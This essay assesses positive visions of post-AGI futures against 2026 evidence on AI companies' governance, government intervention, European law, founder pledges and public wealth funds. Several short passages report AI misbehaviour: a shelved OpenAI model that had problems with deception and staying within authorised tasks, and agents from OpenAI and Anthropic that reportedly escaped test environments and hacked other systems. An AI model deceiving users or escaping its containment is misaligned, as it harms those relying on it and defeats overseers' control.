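*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, sorts ideas rather than documents into five overlapping groups. These range from futures in which abundance makes cooperation worthwhile to bargains in which humanity accepts a limited share of the universe from its AI successors. Its main criticism is that most visions describe a final outcome but not the dangerous period before it, when AI is improving quickly and power is "up for grabs".

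The codes give some support to the idea that writing a timeline leads authors to state their assumptions. Plan A and the worldbuilding contest both required a year-by-year account, and both state every assumption. An author who has to describe 2031, for example, must decide who signs the agreement that year. But a timeline does not guarantee that authors will give reasons for their assumptions, since three of the contest's four codes are only "stated as a condition".

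*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* also lists dispersed power as a precondition of the futures based on abundance. No one must gain a decisive advantage before the means of cooperating are in place, because a country that can take what it wants has little reason to bargain. Amodei's coalition would deliberately break this condition by seeking military superiority while offering to share AI's benefits. The two kinds of vision promise similar abundance, but a government could not pursue both at once.

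The post traces many such disagreements to what people fear most. People who worry about terrorists with powerful AI tend to accept more concentrated power, while those who worry about a permanent ruler accept some disorder to avoid one. The post also points out that dispersed power still needs a controller. If everyone has a right to leave a society they dislike, something must be strong enough to enforce that right against any ruler, and nobody can opt out of its authority.

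The post recommends speeding up tools that help people forecast, negotiate and check that others are keeping their promises, and this recommendation suits nearly every vision. Such tools would be useful to a coalition, the parties to a treaty or a legislature designing a tax. But it matters who builds them, because neither side in a negotiation would be wise to rely on a tool the other had trained.

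## Whether firms, governments and donors have behaved as assumed

Most authors who rely on a benevolent developer, a cooperative government or a generous winner give no reason to expect one. By the end of 2026 there was some evidence of how developers, governments and donors behave. OpenAI and Anthropic had both rewritten the rules on who owns and controls them, the American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, and Anthropic's founders had promised to give away most of their shares.

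A company's good behaviour is weak evidence of benevolence if it is also profitable. As in the negation test, the useful cases are those where a benevolent developer would act differently from an ordinary company. Accepting a cost that neither the law nor customers impose supports the assumption that a developer is benevolent, while dropping a commitment because it has become expensive counts against it.

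### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, set up a company that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The cap was 100 times the investment for the first investors, and OpenAI expected it to be lower for later ones. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which kept control of the company.

OpenAI's cap on investors' profits would matter only if the company became extremely profitable, but its leaders describe a future in which it does. Investors also agreed to the cap early, when the profits they would give up were hypothetical.

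The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double roughly every four years, and an investment growing more slowly than 20% a year would never reach it.

OpenAI then removed the cap altogether. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes Altman's explanation that the structure had made sense when one project looked likely to dominate advanced AI. If several companies share the market, though, none is likely to earn enough to reach such a high cap, so investors would have little reason to want it gone. Obsolete also reports that recent investors could reclaim tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI did not remove its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines.

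The October 2025 restructuring gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ordinary shares instead. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued these shares at about $130 billion and said the Foundation would receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's 27% stake at around $135 billion, which implies that the company was worth $500 billion and the Foundation owned 26% of it.

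As a simplified example of the change, suppose the investors' caps totaled $1 trillion and the nonprofit received nothing until the company had paid investors that amount.

| Total paid to owners over time | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

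The Foundation does better under the new arrangement until total payments reach about $1.35 trillion, and worse after that. It got a more certain share of moderate profits by giving up most of its claim on the enormous ones that the vision documents predict. New share issues could reduce its 26% stake.

OpenAI kept its promise to share the profits in some form, but dropped the part that would have had the most effect in the future its leaders expect. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on a developer's early commitments.

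Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, says the nonprofit still controls the company. Two state attorneys general took part in the 18-month negotiations. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so they are among the few outsiders who can hold OpenAI to its nonprofit purpose. Other people who might have benefited from the profit cap had no obvious way to defend it.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

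Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it added a second centre of power. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, which leaves all the public shareholders together with 49.9% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Issuing new stock cannot dilute the founders' vote, and the share lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

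However, the founders do not control the board. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), shareholders (in practice, the founders) elect three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four.

If the founders wanted to release a profitable model that the trust's four directors thought dangerous, those directors could outvote the other three, and a board can normally replace a chief executive. An investor who wanted a faster release could not remove the trust's directors. This protects against the shareholder pressure that an ordinary company faces.

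The arrangement still requires trust in two small groups, the founders and the trustees, instead of one. If they agreed, nobody else inside the company could stop them. The existing trustees choose new ones, who serve one-year terms that the trust can renew indefinitely. The public and customers have no vote.

Outsiders also know little about how secure the trust's power is. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post written shortly before the share sale, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust without its consent. But the trust's own agreement is not public, and loops presumes it gives a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the trust.

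Anthropic can face commercial pressure without a shareholder vote. Zinner reports that the company has agreed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and other infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Several suppliers also own shares, mostly without a general vote, but their contracts cover what happens if Anthropic does not pay. The trust's directors would have to weigh any delay to a new model against those bills.

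### Safety decisions that no law required

The best evidence for a benevolent developer is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company refused to loosen it. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". It had never done this to an American company before, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. A federal court ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

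An ordinary company would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Anthropic's refusal distinguishes it from one better than most cases do. The case also shows how little one company's refusal achieves if a competitor is willing to do the work. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

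The decision must have cost OpenAI some sales, and no published rule required it. But customers don't want an agent that deceives them, so an ordinary company might have done the same. OpenAI also set the standard itself and could have lowered it. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

On 9 October, less than two weeks after the report about the shelved model, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

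The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. He says talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the case had discouraged open disagreement.

An outsider would need to see what the researchers sent and what they had permission to send to know who is right. If OpenAI's account is correct, the case is weak evidence about its benevolence, since a careful developer also has secrets to protect. Either way, the company decided how much its staff could tell an outside evaluator. An evaluator with a legal right to information would depend less on that decision.

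### What the American government did in June 2026

The Commerce Department was the only outsider that stopped an Anthropic product in 2026. Visions that rely on governments assume more than this, namely that governments will make rules and apply them. A published law that binds every company and lets them appeal would support this assumption. Inaction would count against it, and so would officials using power without a stated rule.

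The American government moved quickly that summer.

- On 2 June Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners.
- On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, wherever they were, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees, and the company switched the models off for everyone.
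- On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch in early July.
- On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is much milder. Nothing in its framework authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models the framework covers. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company cannot sue on the grounds that officials ignored it.

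The government had a serious argument for intervening. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that the White House called the ban a last resort. Anthropic later agreed to let federal authorities test its advanced models before release, which is close to what many safety advocates had wanted.

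The legal basis was less secure. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the government could not impose licensing unless an existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new one. The government already has the power to control exports, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether that power applies. Shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export, but it is less obvious that a company exports anything when its computers in America answer a question from someone in France.

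Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* in Lawfare, points out that the government has still not published its framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. Conner had argued against it at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to any president having this power alone and in secret. For example, officials could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other.

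The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often opposes Trump, and the R Street Institute, which usually wants less regulation, both concluded that the June ban amounted to the compulsory approval that the order had ruled out.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open models, including the advanced ones from Chinese companies. Congress might find this large gap hard to fill. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate models whose weights are public.

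These events partly support the assumption about government at home. Washington withdrew two leading models with a single letter, which shows that it can act quickly and forcefully enough to restrain an AI company. But it did this without the kind of pre-agreed rule that Buchanan asked for. A company cannot plan around an unpublished framework, and a later president could abandon it without asking Congress.

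The episode is also almost no evidence of whether Congress would pass a tax on AI wealth and keep it, since a single department can stop a dangerous product in a few days.

### Europe's law

The European Union has come much closer to what the visions assume. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Developers know the rules in advance and can challenge a fine in court.

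The Commission has had these powers for only four months. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to such tests. If they are right, the Act may not cover some of the most dangerous things a developer does, because these happen before there is a product to regulate.

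### Agreements between countries

The AI Act is also an agreement between 27 countries, and probably the best evidence that states can bind one another on AI. But these countries already shared a parliament and a court. The United States and China share neither, so Europe's success is weak evidence that an agreement like the one in Plan A is possible.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows how one country can act without the others. A Canadian hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it for more than two weeks because of a letter to an American company, and the Canadian government would have had no say. The White House had promised allies access to American technology the year before, but a government deciding whether to depend on it now has a reason to hesitate. Conner adds that outsiders don't know whether the new framework stops companies from sharing their models with foreign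 governments.

Britain has proposed a more cooperative approach. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial use. The compact is only a proposal so far. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so slow negotiations could delay the law.

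Trump had told foreign leaders eleven days earlier that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The United States belongs to the G20, and if it refused to sign a compact, the compact would leave out the government with the most influence over the leading developers.

This may still be consistent with the June ban. A president who wants to decide case by case has good reason to dislike rules, since a treaty would limit the government as well as the companies. If so, a country's intervention at home is a poor guide to how it will behave in negotiations.

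### What the donors have promised

Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares. At $88.91 a share, the price at the end of the first week of trading in November, the 80% they have pledged to give away was worth about $120 billion in total, and each founder would keep a little over $4 billion.

In October Anthropic added its own promise. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a new Public Benefit Fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Possible uses include donating to charities and paying particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI.

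Anthropic expects about 20% of its shares to go to the public good through these promises, its employees' pledges and its own matching donations, according to the announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Based on the share counts, roughly 8 percentage points would come from the founders and 5 from the fund, leaving about 7 for the employees' pledges and the matching donations.

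The total would be about $300 billion, several times the endowment of the Gates Foundation. That is a very large sum for philanthropy, but it wouldn't go far as a way of sharing the income from AI. It would pay every American adult $1,200 once, whereas Altman's 2021 tax was supposed to pay about $13,500 every year. Everyone on Earth would get less than $40 if it were divided equally. Donors can do far more good by concentrating on people in great need, but then the money is no longer a general share in the gains.

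Anthropic's fund is also an unusual donor because the company will own it. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity for flexibility. A charity would have to spend its assets on charitable purposes, and an attorney general could sue it if it didn't. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the company had not yet decided who would receive the money or how it would govern the fund.

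OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in this respect, because the Foundation is a separate nonprofit and already owns its shares. But the Foundation both controls OpenAI and is meant to draw money from it, and these roles could conflict. Selling many of its shares to pay for medical research, for instance, might weaken its influence over the company.

Anthropic's founders have avoided the conflict between giving away shares and keeping control. Their special share carries no claim on profits, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still keep a say in the controlling vote. Donating doesn't reduce their control, so the pledge is easier to keep, but it also does nothing to spread control of the technology.

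### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause, a promise to share profits above a very high threshold, is a more formal version of the voluntary-redistribution assumption. It appeared in the 2019 worldbuilding brief, and in 2020 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed it as a legal contract.

*The Missing Institution*, by Yelizarova, who also helped run the later worldbuilding contest, describes the proposal and its weaknesses but names no company that has signed it. The closest thing to it in practice was OpenAI's profit cap, which predated the proposal and no longer exists.

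Yelizarova thinks the original version is probably not enough. Profits are easy to disguise, as Altman argued in 2021, so a company could stay below the threshold indefinitely. The threshold might also be too high. Her example is 1% of world GDP, now more than $1 trillion a year. If three companies equally shared the $3 trillion a year that Amodei imagines the AI industry earning, none would owe anything.

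Like Altman, she thinks shares might work better. A public body would have to acquire them before the companies became too expensive, and guess correctly which part of the industry would end up with the profits. Developers could also require companies that replace many workers to pay into a global fund in return for access to AI. But a developer that didn't ask for the payment would attract its rivals' customers.

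### Who can enforce a promise, and who can undo it

These promises take different legal forms, and the form often matters more than the amount.

| Form | Example | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The Anthropic founders' promise to give away 80% | Usually nobody, until a charity receives the shares | The person who made it |
| Charter | The trust's right to elect four of Anthropic's directors | The trust, the company and some large shareholders | Those with the votes to amend it, with the trust's consent |
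| Contract | OpenAI's profit cap, or a signed Windfall Clause | The parties who signed it | The same parties, if they all agree |
| Tax | Altman's proposed levy on companies and land | The government | The legislature |

At first, the main penalty for breaking a pledge is embarrassment. But a founder who has transferred shares to an independent charity cannot take them back, and American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a named charity that has already spent money in reliance on it.

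Contracts are much harder to escape, but only if someone wants to enforce them. Anthropic's suppliers certainly would enforce theirs, but OpenAI's profit cap was an agreement between the company and its investors, and both gained from removing it. The nonprofit was supposed to represent everyone else, with oversight from the attorneys general. A Windfall Clause would have the same flaw unless an independent body could sue to enforce it and had to consent to any change.

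The main advantage of a tax over the other three is that it does not depend on the consent of the companies that pay it. But a legislature can repeal a tax quickly, while the charter of a well-designed trust might survive many changes of government. An author who wants sharing to last for decades might therefore combine the two, with a tax to collect the money and an independent fund that owns it.

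### Funds that already pay dividends

OpenAI and Senator Sanders have proposed public wealth funds for AI, but these are not yet law. Yelizarova compares two working funds that draw on other kinds of wealth. Alaska uses oil revenue to pay each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 in a typical year. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year from casino profits.

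The Alaskan and Cherokee payments differ in how safe they are. Alaskans don't own any part of their fund, and the state can cut the dividend when its budget is short. Tribal law protects the Cherokee payments, and a trust holds each child's share until adulthood. A national AI fund could copy either model, and the choice would matter a good deal to someone with no other income.

When people are given shares outright, a few buyers may acquire them cheaply, a risk that also applies to Altman's 2021 plan. After the fall of the Soviet Union, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many were short of cash and had no experience of stock markets, so they sold the vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became enormously rich. Czechoslovakia tried something similar in a more stable economy, explained it better to the public, and had better results.

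Alaska's fund also owns shares in large technology companies, so its residents already receive a little of the profit from AI without any special law.

### Whether the reasons to share would last

This evidence all comes from companies that still need skilled staff, customers and the goodwill of regulators. It may be a poor guide to how a developer would behave once it no longer needed them. Like Amodei, Carvalho (2025) warns in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that ordinary people could lose their leverage once the economy no longer needs their work. Carvalho argues that advanced economies built their welfare states partly to head off revolution, and that an elite that could produce and defend everything it wanted with machines would have no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

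Yelizarova is more hopeful, because she expects mass unemployment to leave businesses short of customers. Governments might then pay people simply to keep the economy going. For a while, even selfish owners could have reason to support this. A car maker, for example, cannot sell to people with no income, so it would gain from payments to all of them even if it did not want to pay its share of the tax.

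The two disagree about whether owners would still need customers. In Carvalho's scenario, owners could have their machines make what they wanted for themselves, and the car maker would not need to sell any cars. The time to turn a pledge into a transfer, or a proposed tax into law, would be before then, while the people meant to benefit can still refuse to work, buy or vote as the owners would like.
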